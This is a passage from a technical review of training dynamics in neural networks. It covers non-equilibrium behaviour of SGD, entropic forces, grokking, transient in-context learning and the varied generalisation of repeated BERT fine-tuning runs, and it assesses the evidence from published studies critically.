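The ring is not at equilibrium even when its links are identical. Clockwise jumps outnumber anticlockwise ones by e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, but the probability of each of the three states stays constant. A snapshot of many such systems would look exactly like an equilibrium in which the three states have equal energy.

In the one-dimensional example, the two minima behave differently. A steady probability current on a line must be the same at every point, and it must be zero because no probability leaves through the ends. The example therefore satisfies detailed balance, but with a potential that differs from the loss.

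A network with two weights can have both problems at once. Let the loss be

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(x^2+3y^2\right)$$

and let the noise be the same everywhere but correlated, so that kicks in x and y tend to have the same sign:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The steady distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve. Its covariance Σ satisfies HΣ + ΣH = 2D, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. Solving for Σ gives, up to a constant,

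$$-\ln p = 3.08x^2-4.62xy+9.23y^2$$

The origin is still the most probable point, but the valley is now tilted, since the loss has no xy term. The probability also flows, with average velocity

$$\frac{J}{p}=\big(-0.23x+0.92y,\;-0.31x+0.23y\big)$$

This flow runs clockwise around the origin. The noise tends to push copies out along the diagonal, and the gradient then pulls y back toward zero three times as fast as x, so they return by a different route. The circulation would stop if the noise in x and y were uncorrelated or if the two curvatures were equal. For any number of weights, a quadratic loss with constant noise has no circulation exactly when HD = DH, which means that the noise and the curvature share axes.

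Such circulation can be hard to see. Here the average flow takes about 13 units of time to complete a loop, but a copy's value of x stays correlated with its earlier value for only about one unit, so a single run would look like random jitter.

### An effective potential for SGD

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, worked out a general version of this analysis. Let C(θ) be the covariance of the gradients from individual examples, and let τ = η/(2S), where η is the learning rate and S the batch size. Assuming that SGD has a unique steady distribution ρ, they defined an effective potential by treating ρ as if it were a Gibbs distribution:

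$$\Phi(\theta)=-\tau\ln\rho(\theta)$$

They then split the force that the loss exerts on the weights:

$$-\nabla L = -C\,\nabla\Phi+\tau\,\nabla\cdot C+j$$

On their own, the first two terms on the right would produce the distribution ρ with no current. The remainder, j, is the average velocity of the circulation, like the flow in the two-weight example. Chaudhari and Soatto assumed that j has zero divergence, meaning that it moves probability around without piling it up anywhere. Under this assumption, they showed that the average of Φ minus τ times the entropy falls throughout training until the distribution reaches ρ. With a suitable choice of units, Φ equals the loss if and only if C is the same at every point and in every direction.

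Up to a constant, the free energy is τ times a standard measure of the difference between the current distribution and ρ. This measure falls for any memoryless random process with a unique steady state, so the fall in free energy becomes a prediction about networks only when someone can calculate Φ without already knowing ρ.

Chaudhari and Soatto also state that Φ depends on the architecture and the data but not on the learning rate or batch size. The one-dimensional formula contradicts this when the noise varies. In their notation, it gives

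$$\Phi(\theta)=\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{C(\theta)}\,d\theta+\tau\ln C(\theta)$$

and the last term changes with τ. In the example with two minima, it accounts for the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

### Evidence from small classifiers

Chaudhari and Soatto measured C in classifiers with up to about 27,000 weights. Only 0.3% to 2% of the directions had noticeable noise, and its strength varied enormously among them. These strengths barely changed from 20% of the way through training to the end, so Chaudhari and Soatto treated the noise as nearly constant. However, the noisy directions could have rotated while the strengths stayed the same. The measurements also came from the paths that training followed, not from the barriers between solutions, where Landauer's effect operates.

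Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation in an even smaller network, with 16 hidden units, that learned to recognise digits from images of 7 by 7 pixels. They trained it for 100,000 epochs and saved the weights after every epoch except the first 1,000. The changes in the weights contained slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long intervals. The gradient on the full dataset also stayed large, falling by only a factor of about three over the run. They interpreted these results as signs that SGD moves in closed loops.

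I don't think the measurements establish that. Weights drifting slowly across a flat region would also change at low frequencies and stay correlated for a long time, and the image classifiers in the previous section did drift this way. A more direct test would follow pairs of weights and count how often their path turns clockwise and how often anticlockwise.

Chaudhari and Soatto's illustration of a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby paths, is also artificial, because they added a rotating force by hand that is not the gradient of any loss. The example has two minima with a saddle point between them, and the motion circles the saddle when the rotating force is strong enough.

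### Oscillation and anomalous diffusion

Larger networks also keep moving after their performance has levelled off. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five standard image classifiers for ten epochs. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the weights at which training resumed grew as kᶜ, where k is the number of steps. Ordinary Brownian motion has c = 1, and other values indicate anomalous diffusion.

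To explain this, they modelled SGD with momentum β as a particle of mass η(1 + β)/2 moving through a fluid with friction 1 − β. They solved the model exactly for linear regression. To apply it to trained networks, they assumed that the loss is a quadratic bowl and that the gradient noise is proportional to the bowl's curvature.

Under a Gibbs distribution with temperature T, the variance of the weights along a direction of curvature h is T/h, so the weights spread further along shallow directions. If the noise is proportional to h, each direction has its own temperature, also proportional to h, and the weights spread equally in every direction. Kunin and colleagues tested this in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet by comparing the steepest and thirtieth-steepest directions. The curvatures differed by a factor of about six, so a single temperature would make the spread about 2.4 times as wide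 along the shallower direction, but the weights spread about equally along both.

In 2021, Yuhai Tu and Yu Feng reported an even stronger departure from equilibrium. They found that the variance of the weights was inversely related to the flatness of the loss, so the weights varied most along the steepest directions.

In the model of Kunin and colleagues, noise and curvature share the same axes, so no probability circulates among the weights. It does circulate when one plots a weight's position against its velocity, and ResNet-18's path in such plots looked like a noisy clockwise rotation. But that rotation is weak evidence against equilibrium. A pendulum jostled by still air at a uniform temperature makes the same loops, because its position increases whenever its velocity is positive. The unequal temperatures are better evidence. Kunin and colleagues also disputed Chaudhari and Soatto's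 closed loops, because a real network has many unrelated frequencies of oscillation and its path should fill a surface without repeating.

Their most accurate prediction was the average squared length of a step, which should be proportional to

$$\frac{\eta^2}{S(1-\beta^2)}$$

They estimated the constant from one setting and used it to predict the step lengths for other learning rates, batch sizes and momenta almost exactly. But adding up independent gradient noise with momentum gives the same formula whatever the potential is, so the result confirms that the noise stayed about the same across settings and does not test the effective potential.

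The distance travelled depends more on the shape of the bowl. When the learning rate is high, the weights overshoot and turn back, so successive movements partly cancel. Kunin and colleagues found that higher learning rates lowered the exponent c. In a true bowl, the distance would eventually stop growing, but the shallowest directions would take the longest to reach their limit. Ten epochs are too few to tell whether ResNet-18 was in such a bowl or still drifting.

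### Entropic forces

Many of the directions along which a network can drift come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) calculated which point along such a direction SGD tends toward, without needing to know the steady distribution.

A gradient step has a finite length, so it does not quite follow the smooth downhill path. To first order in the learning rate, one can correct for this by following the smooth path of a different loss,

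$$L_{\mathrm{eff}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\,|\nabla L_B(\theta)|^2$$

where λ is the weight decay and the last term averages the squared gradient over batches. Ziyin and colleagues call this term an effective entropy and its downhill pull an entropic force. It is a different quantity from the entropy of the earlier sections, which was the logarithm of a volume. It is smaller where the gradient noise is weaker, so SGD tends to move to quieter places even when the loss does not change.

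Rescaling a ReLU unit, which does not change the network's function, shows how the force works. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c divides the incoming gradients by c and multiplies the outgoing gradients by c. If their average squared sizes were a and b, the extra term becomes proportional to

$$\frac{a}{c^2}+b\,c^2$$

This is smallest when the two parts are equal. For a = 16 and b = 1, the minimum is at c = 2, where each part is 4. The loss is the same for every value of c, but the entropic force pushes c toward this minimum.

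With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights would never change, so the network would retain this trace of its initialisation. Ziyin and colleagues proved that finite steps and noise generally remove such symmetries. A continuous symmetry can survive only if it preserves the length of the weight vector, as a rotation does. Swapping two hidden units is a discrete symmetry and also survives.

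The theorem implies that the gradients of different layers of a ReLU network should have equal average squared size. Ziyin and colleagues compare this to equipartition, the equal sharing of energy among the components of a gas at equilibrium. In a two-layer network trained on MNIST images with labels from a noisy teacher, the imbalance between the layers' gradients fell together with the extra term and was unrelated to the loss.

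Weight decay pulls the network towards equal weights instead of equal gradients. The compromise between two layers satisfies

$$\eta\left(g_1^2-g_2^2\right)=2\lambda\left(w_1^2-w_2^2\right)$$

where g² and w² are the squared sizes of each layer's gradient and weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the two effects are comparable when the squared gradient is about 1% of the squared weights. If the gradient is much smaller than that, weight decay dominates.

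When a network fits every example perfectly, the gradient noise disappears and so does the force. Without weight decay, the final weights then still depend on the initial weights along these directions.

Ziyin and colleagues report that the total gradient of a ResNet-18 rose when they cut its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain this, since a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. But the network used normalisation and weight decay, so its weights would shrink after the cut and its gradients would grow even without an entropic force.

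### What the theory predicts about representations

Each hidden layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on similar data learn similar representations. Ziyin and colleagues proved an extreme version for deep linear networks. At the lowest point of the effective loss, without weight decay and with a vanishing learning rate, the representations in every hidden layer of one network match those in every hidden layer of another, except for rotation and scale. The networks can differ in depth and width, and each can receive its own invertible linear transformation of the data.

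The ordinary loss does not require this match. Inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next changes the hidden representation but not the output, so almost all perfect solutions fail to match. The match also disappears when weight decay, rather than gradient noise, determines which solution training reaches. The match therefore depends on which of these two arbitrarily small influences is present, and neither appears in the original loss.

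In the main experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on MNIST, one of them on images scrambled by a random matrix. The representations became almost perfectly aligned across all pairs of layers, in both linear networks and networks with a smooth nonlinearity. In a separate test with two-layer networks, strong weight decay removed the alignment, as the theory predicts.

The main experiment ran for only five epochs and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. An entropic force is weak at low learning rates, so some of the alignment may come from the path the networks took during gradient descent. The representations of large pretrained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) were also clearly similar, though they did not match perfectly.

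The theorem shows that a network's representation can stop depending on where training started. This matters to anyone who wants to interpret hidden layers, but it does not by itself predict the network's behaviour, because all the solutions the theorem compares compute the same function.

The same theory implies that SGD does not always move toward flat minima. For a two-layer linear network with two outputs, it predicts that SGD reaches the flattest solution when the label noise is equally strong in both. In a simple case that Ziyin and colleagues solve, reducing the noise variance of one output to a hundredth of the other's makes the predicted solution about 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one, and reducing it to a ten-thousandth makes it about 18 times as sharp. The best input–output function is the same in all three cases, so the label noise alone determines which weights implement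 it.

Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only networks with explicit symmetries. When a solution becomes very sharp, higher-order terms start to matter, and the effective loss above no longer explains how training proceeds.

### Whether a corrected potential is enough

With a corrected potential, someone could still predict a network without inspecting its weights. The gradient noise comes from the same examples, loss and architecture as the gradient, so in principle a theorist could calculate it before training. But the calculation also needs the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. If these differ, two laboratories with the same loss, data and architecture could have different potentials, so the objective alone would not be enough to predict either laboratory's network.

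The behaviour of a network taken from a steady state depends on the distribution of weights, whether or not probability is circulating. Circulation is therefore less of an obstacle to prediction than the difficulty of calculating that distribution. For a classifier with 27,000 weights, C has about 364 million independent entries at each point of weight space, and Landauer's argument means that a theorist needs these entries along the routes between solutions as well as at the solutions.

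I think the correction is most useful for questions about a single valley. Near a minimum, a theorist can often treat the noise as constant and solve for the spread of the weights. Along a symmetry, the loss is flat and the noise changes in a known way, so the theorist can use the effective loss to get a definite answer about layers or representations. Predicting which of several valleys training will reach requires much more information.

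It also requires enough time, as in the binary perceptron. Halving the noise everywhere in the example with two minima would raise the density at A from 300 to about 44,000 times that at B. But the barrier would then multiply the time to escape from B by about 22,000 instead of 150.

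## Small transformers whose solution depends on when training stops

Some tasks are small enough that researchers can keep training a network long after its loss seems to have settled. In two of these tasks, a transformer moves from one solution to another during a single run, so predicting what the trained network does requires knowing when training stopped. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, read a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predict what comes next.

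### Memorising first, generalising later

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on such equations. They gave every number an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information that 4 follows 3.

Power and colleagues' best-known run used division modulo 97. The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half for 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only after nearly a million. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. Division modulo a prime number becomes subtraction when one relabels the symbols, so the task is closely related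 to the modular addition that many later studies use.

After 10,000 training steps, a small transformer had done little more than memorise half of a set of division equations, but after a million steps it could solve the rest too. The objective, data, architecture and optimiser were the same throughout.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In another task, the network had to combine two reorderings of five objects. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make that time five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together.

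Weight decay shortens the delay before the network generalizes. Power and colleagues compared several changes to the training recipe, allowing 100,000 steps for each. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples the network needed to generalize compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their initial values worked almost as well as pulling them towards zero, so a preference for small weights can be only part of the reason weight decay helps. Adding noise to training also helped.

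Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking, the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising, by the length of the weight vector. Plotted against that length, the training loss is L-shaped and the test loss is U-shaped. A network with a long weight vector can therefore fit its examples while still far from the middle range where it would generalise, and weight decay slowly shortens the vector to that range. They used this explanation to remove grokking from arithmetic tasks and produce it in tasks with images, language and molecules.

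Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that continuous-time gradient descent with a small weight decay λ has two phases. Training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches a surface where the gradient of the loss vanishes. At a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along that surface towards shorter weight vectors. The proof assumes that training would converge without weight decay. With cross-entropy loss, training does not converge once the network fits every example, because scaling up the outputs always lowers the loss further. Weight decay also cannot be the whole explanation, since the million-step run had none.

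### A phase transition at equilibrium

Some physicists have compared grokking to boiling because it is so abrupt. In a first-order phase transition such as boiling, the free energy has two separate minima. As conditions change, the minimum that was lower becomes the higher of the two, and the equilibrium state jumps to the other.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found such a transition by extending the theory of Seroussi and colleagues from the section on the perceptron. Their networks were not transformers. A student with one hidden layer learned from a teacher whose output was a linear function of the input plus a cubic correction, both along a single direction. For each hidden unit, let Φ be the overlap between its incoming weights and the teacher's direction. With d inputs, training with Langevin noise until equilibrium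 gives

$$p(\Phi)\propto e^{-d\,g(\Phi)}$$

where g is a free energy per input. Because d multiplies g, even a small difference between two minima decides where nearly all the units are. The shape of g depends on

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,dN}$$

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise and σ_a² a constant that sets the size of the output weights.

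Below u ≈ 30.2, the lowest minimum is at Φ = 0, and the units have learned nothing about the teacher's direction. At u ≈ 30.2, two minima near Φ = ±1 become equally low. Some units align with the teacher while others stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour, because each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error and so makes aligning less advantageous. With more data or less noise, all the units align.

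For a network with 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples, u reaches 30.2 when σ² is about 0.18. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 student networks at each of several sizes, and the students began to learn the cubic part of the teacher at about that noise level. The measured distribution of Φ also came closer to the predicted one as the networks grew. An infinitely wide network would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

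Training time does not appear in this theory. The transition appears across networks trained to equilibrium with different noise, amounts of data or widths. The main calculation replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues report, however, that the same feature learning occurs with finite datasets. For modular addition, they solved the equations for a network that sees every pair of numbers, which leaves no unseen pairs to test it on. Their result shows that a useful feature can appear suddenly at equilibrium. Applying it to Power's run requires assuming that more training acts like more data.

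### Relaxation without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, instead compare the network to a glass. A liquid becomes a glass when it cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves, and the glass then slowly approaches equilibrium. They propose that an optimiser that drives the loss down quickly leaves the network in a glassy, memorising state, and that grokking is the slow relaxation afterwards.

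The four researchers had earlier used Wang–Landau sampling to measure entropy in small classifiers, in the work by Yang and colleagues described above. They then applied it to a one-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 67 from half of each table. The addition task alone took 60 million updates, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per million.

Ordinary training first reached a low training loss with poor test accuracy, then high test accuracy at a similar loss. If the second stage required crossing a free-energy barrier, networks with intermediate test accuracy should occupy less volume than networks with lower or higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found no such dip in volume. They also found that the test accuracy of the highest-entropy networks changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump.

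At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks for x + y and x² + y generalised far better than the networks ordinary training reached at the same loss. For x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained networks nor the highest-entropy ones generalised. Power and colleagues had found the same rule modulo 97 unlearnable even with 95% of the table. So where the network could learn the rule, an equilibrium calculation would have correctly predicted the final solution but not the earlier memorising one.

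Two interventions support the glass comparison. When Zhang and colleagues held the length of the weight vector at 30, which largely removes grokking, training stayed close to the equilibrium curve. They also built an optimiser, WanD, from their sampling method. It generalised on modular addition after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight vector grew to a length of about 175. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must shrink its weights to generalise. But WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalisation, and they have tried it only on arithmetic.

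Zhang and colleagues' entropy measurements do not establish their conclusion that grokking is not a first-order transition. Training loss and test accuracy are only two summaries of hundreds of thousands of weights. Two regions can match on both and still be separated by a barrier that appears only when one measures something else, such as the alignment of individual units. Rubin and colleagues also compared equilibria at different noise levels, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared networks at different losses with a fixed training set. Both groups could be right about their own systems, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and data explain the disagreement.

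A long delay does not require a barrier. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression. The loss in ordinary linear regression has a single valley, so slow movement along a nearly flat direction is enough to cause a delay. A transformer's gradients are also tiny near a perfect fit, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to this.

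How much the waiting time varies between runs could help distinguish the two explanations. The time to cross a single barrier by chance has a standard deviation across runs about equal to its mean, whereas a steady drift would take a similar time in each run.

### The same features in different encodings

Grokking and steady learning, in which training and test loss fall together, can end with similar accuracy but may not produce the same network. *Same features, different encodings*, which Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton presented to the American Physical Society in 2025, reports both kinds of learning in each of three tasks. The tasks were modular addition, recognising MNIST digits, and recognising the phase of an Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down.

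The two routes led to the same features. In the Ising task, for example, the networks learned to calculate the energy of a snapshot. But the weights encoded those features with efficiencies that differed by as much as a factor of ten. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), a related paper by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, compared two tasks and traced much of the difference to a stage of steady training in which compressibility trades off linearly against loss. Grokking lacks this stage. Networks in it could be compressed 25-fold, five times as much as after grokking.

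Saxe and colleagues described this pattern in deep linear networks, where the trained network's behaviour does not depend on its initialization but its internal representation may. A theory that predicts features from the objective could succeed in these tasks even if it failed to predict how many weights the network uses to represent them.

In the case studies, the time to grokking appeared to follow a power law in weight decay over more than four orders of magnitude, and the weights typically shrank exponentially during the plateau. Boursier's theorem gives a time proportional to 1/λ, which would be one such power law.

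### In-context ability that appears and fades

A transformer can also change from a general solution to a memorised one. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without changing the weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this ability with linear regression. Each training sequence contained inputs x and outputs w·x plus noise, and the transformer had to predict the next output. The hidden vector w defined the task, and the researchers drew it from a fixed list.

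A network can solve this problem by memorising the list and working out which vector on it fits the examples. It can also estimate w directly by ridge regression, which works for vectors outside the list too. Memorising gives the lowest expected loss because every training sequence uses a vector from the list.

With up to about 64 tasks in the list, the transformers memorised them and failed on new ones. With many more, they learned the general method. In experiments with small transformers, the learning curves for more than about 2,900 tasks resembled those for an unlimited supply. Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the best possible predictor for the training distribution. A prediction that the transformers would learn the solution with the lowest expected loss would therefore have been wrong.

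A model can also learn the general method first and later lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data that the models could predict either from the examples in the input or from associations stored in their weights. In-context learning emerged first and then gave way to the stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. This order is the reverse of grokking. Training a small model for longer to improve its loss could therefore remove an ability it had earlier.

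### Predicting outputs from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe these observations with one formula. They studied linear regression, a classification task and a balls-and-urns task. In the urn task, each urn has its own mixture of m types of ball, and a transformer sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next.

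The generalising predictor, G, adds one to each count. After n draws, of which n_k were of type k, it gives that type a probability of (n_k + 1)/(n + m), where m is the number of types. If four of ten draws were red and there are eight types, the probability of red is 5/18, or about 28%. The memorising predictor, M, averages the mixtures of the D urns used in training, weighting each urn by how well it fits the draws.

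Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a Bayesian choice between M and G. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

and the predicted output of the transformer is

$$qM+(1-q)G,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

ΔL is G's average loss on training sequences minus M's, and one can calculate it without training a network. K_M and K_G are the complexities of M and G. To estimate them, the researchers wrote each predictor as a short program, included any data it needed, compressed the result with each of four standard algorithms and took the smallest size in bits. M needs a list of all D urns, so its complexity grows with D.

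The factor N^(1−α) allows for inefficient learning. An ideal Bayesian learner would extract the same evidence from every example, so the total would grow in proportion to N. In real training, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks as a power law, A/N^α, and summing this gap over the run gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, a hundred times as much training would give only ten times as much evidence.

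Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats per example lower than another's but is 1,000 nats (about 180 bytes) more complex. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. For an ideal learner, with α = 0, γ = 1 and no adjustment to complexity, the better-fitting solution takes over after 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 examples.

| Examples | Evidence minus complexity, in nats | Probability of the complex solution |
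|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | −500 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| 99,900 | −1 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 100,100 | 1 | 73% |
| 101,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

With α = 0.5 and γ still 1, the change would come after 10 billion examples instead, and doubling the complexity would quadruple the wait. In general the crossover comes at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

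### How well the formula fits

The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. For each task and network size, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of transformers saved throughout 11 training runs, each with a different number of tasks. They fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the rest for testing. An earlier method, which fitted the balance between strategies separately in every condition, would have needed over 900 parameters for many of the same comparisons.

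The predictions were accurate for the combinations used in fitting and for those that weren't. On average over 72 variations of task and network, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for linear regression. Mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. The predicted probability q also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a direct measure of whether a transformer's outputs were closer to M or to G.

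The researchers needed outputs from trained networks to find the three parameters, though they never looked at the weights. They also supplied the two candidate strategies, neither of which described the transformer very early in training. The main tests used sequences from the training tasks, so good agreement on them does not guarantee correct predictions for new tasks. The method comes close to predicting a trained network from its objective once someone has run a few similar networks and worked out which solutions are available.

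The parameter β makes the complexity term hard to interpret. Even compressed, a list of 256 urns with eight types of ball takes tens of thousands of bits. If the penalty were that large, the change from G to M would be almost instantaneous, as it is in the table. At high task diversity, however, the transformers moved only slowly towards M, which in this formula requires a penalty of a few nats. So β has to convert a large compressed size into a small penalty. It fell as the networks became wider, which matches their greater tendency to memorise, but no theory supplied its value. Wurgaft and colleagues assumed a simple relation between compressed size and difficulty for a transformer, which they regard as a crucial limitation.

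The formula also implies that the time N* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and the urn experiments showed this. Observing the change with 256 and 512 urns took up to 2 million and 10 million training steps, respectively. In both cases the change came later than predicted.

They also dispute the idea that a transformer trained on enough tasks only gets closer to the general method. In their experiments, the outputs kept moving slowly towards memorisation even at high task diversity. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is the diversity above which the crossover to memorisation takes longer than the experiment. The curves from Raventós and colleagues looked similar after 500,000 and 2 million steps, but a fourfold increase cannot rule out a much later crossover. If the memorising and general methods (M and G) make nearly identical predictions,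 the difference in their loss (ΔL) approaches zero and the general method could last indefinitely.

### More data or more time

Wurgaft and colleagues remark that η acts as a free energy, which suggests that their formula is an equilibrium theory in which the amount of data, N, keeps changing. But N is also the number of training steps, so the formula could equally describe the dynamics of training.

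*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transition. A Bayesian transition happens when adding examples moves most of the posterior probability from one region of weight space to another, and it doesn't involve a training path. A dynamical transition happens during a training run, when the loss stays on a plateau and then suddenly drops.

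Their network squeezes six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. With n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n+c$$

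Here λ is the local learning coefficient, not weight decay, and c is roughly constant. The posterior contains the factor exp(−nL), so adding data is equivalent to lowering the temperature, 1/n, of a Gibbs distribution. The second term comes from volume. In the simplest cases, the weights can vary by about 1/√n in each direction in which the loss rises. Each such direction adds ½ ln n to the term, so λ is half the number of these directions.

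Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes two coordinates of an arrow and one bias, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. The squared error falls from 0.0687 to 0.0482. The probability model uses half the squared error, so the move lowers the free energy by about 0.0103 nats per example and raises it by 1.5 ln n. If we ignore the constants, the two free energies are equal at about 1,000 examples. With fewer, the pentagon is more probable although it fits worse. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and confirmed that the main predicted transition occurs.

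They then trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ jumped up at each drop, so training also moved from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition.

A matching order of solutions is weaker evidence for the analogy than matching times. Chen and colleagues note that gradient descent on deep linear networks shows a similar progression because it passes close to a series of saddle points, and the time it spends near each depends on the slope and on how close it comes. The posterior doesn't contain this information. A Bayesian transition also need not appear in training. In the binary perceptron, the student stayed in a metastable state after the equilibrium had moved to the teacher.

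Grokking does not fit a loss–complexity trade-off at equilibrium. The memorising and generalising networks both fit the training set, so their losses are nearly equal. In Zhang's measurements, the generalising networks occupy the larger volume. At equilibrium, the generalising networks should therefore be more probable from the moment both fit the data, with no period of memorisation. The solution also changes while the training set stays the same, so the change must come from the dynamics.

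Transient in-context learning fits an equilibrium theory more closely. Each training step brings new sequences, so evidence for memorisation accumulates. A gas in a cylinder with a slowly moving piston stays near equilibrium as its volume changes, and a transformer could also stay near equilibrium if it adjusted faster than the evidence grew.

Two features of Wurgaft's results come from outside equilibrium theory. The first is the exponent α, which describes how quickly the transformers learn and which the researchers had to fit. The second is the effect of the learning rate, which has no counterpart in a Bayesian posterior. Gradually lowering the learning rate made the transformers follow the predicted path more closely at first, but the benefit faded later in training.

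The blended output is another difference from thermodynamics. If M and G were separate phases, a single network drawn from the Gibbs distribution would use one or the other, and the mixture would appear only as an average over many networks. Wurgaft's formula instead describes a mixture inside one transformer. The formula's success therefore supports a Bayesian description of the outputs, but does not show that the weights are samples from an equilibrium distribution.

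An experiment could separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training by giving a transformer a fixed set of sequences partway through training and then reusing them. The posterior for that set would stay the same, so if the outputs kept moving towards memorisation, the cause would be further training rather than more evidence.

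## Repeated runs with one objective that generalise differently

The transformers in the previous section changed their solution when trained for longer. Networks can also reach different solutions when the objective, the data and the length of training are the same. The best-known case involves BERT, a language model that researchers fine-tune for particular tasks by briefly training it further on labelled examples.

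In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

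On new MNLI pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with this kind of swap, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Across all the pairs where word overlap is misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would score 50%.

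Some failures occurred in every run. No network got more than 4% right on misleading passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by the claim that the senators helped the managers. The objective and the pretrained weights therefore determined only part of the behaviour on unusual sentences, and the rest varied by chance.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima that training could equally well reach, so small details determine where a run ends up. Their runs shared almost all of their initial weights, and they expected even more variation from repeating BERT's pretraining as well.

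### Separate regions of weight space

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 networks and asked whether they lie in one valley of the loss or in several. For two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they blended the weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two ends:

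$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big],\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

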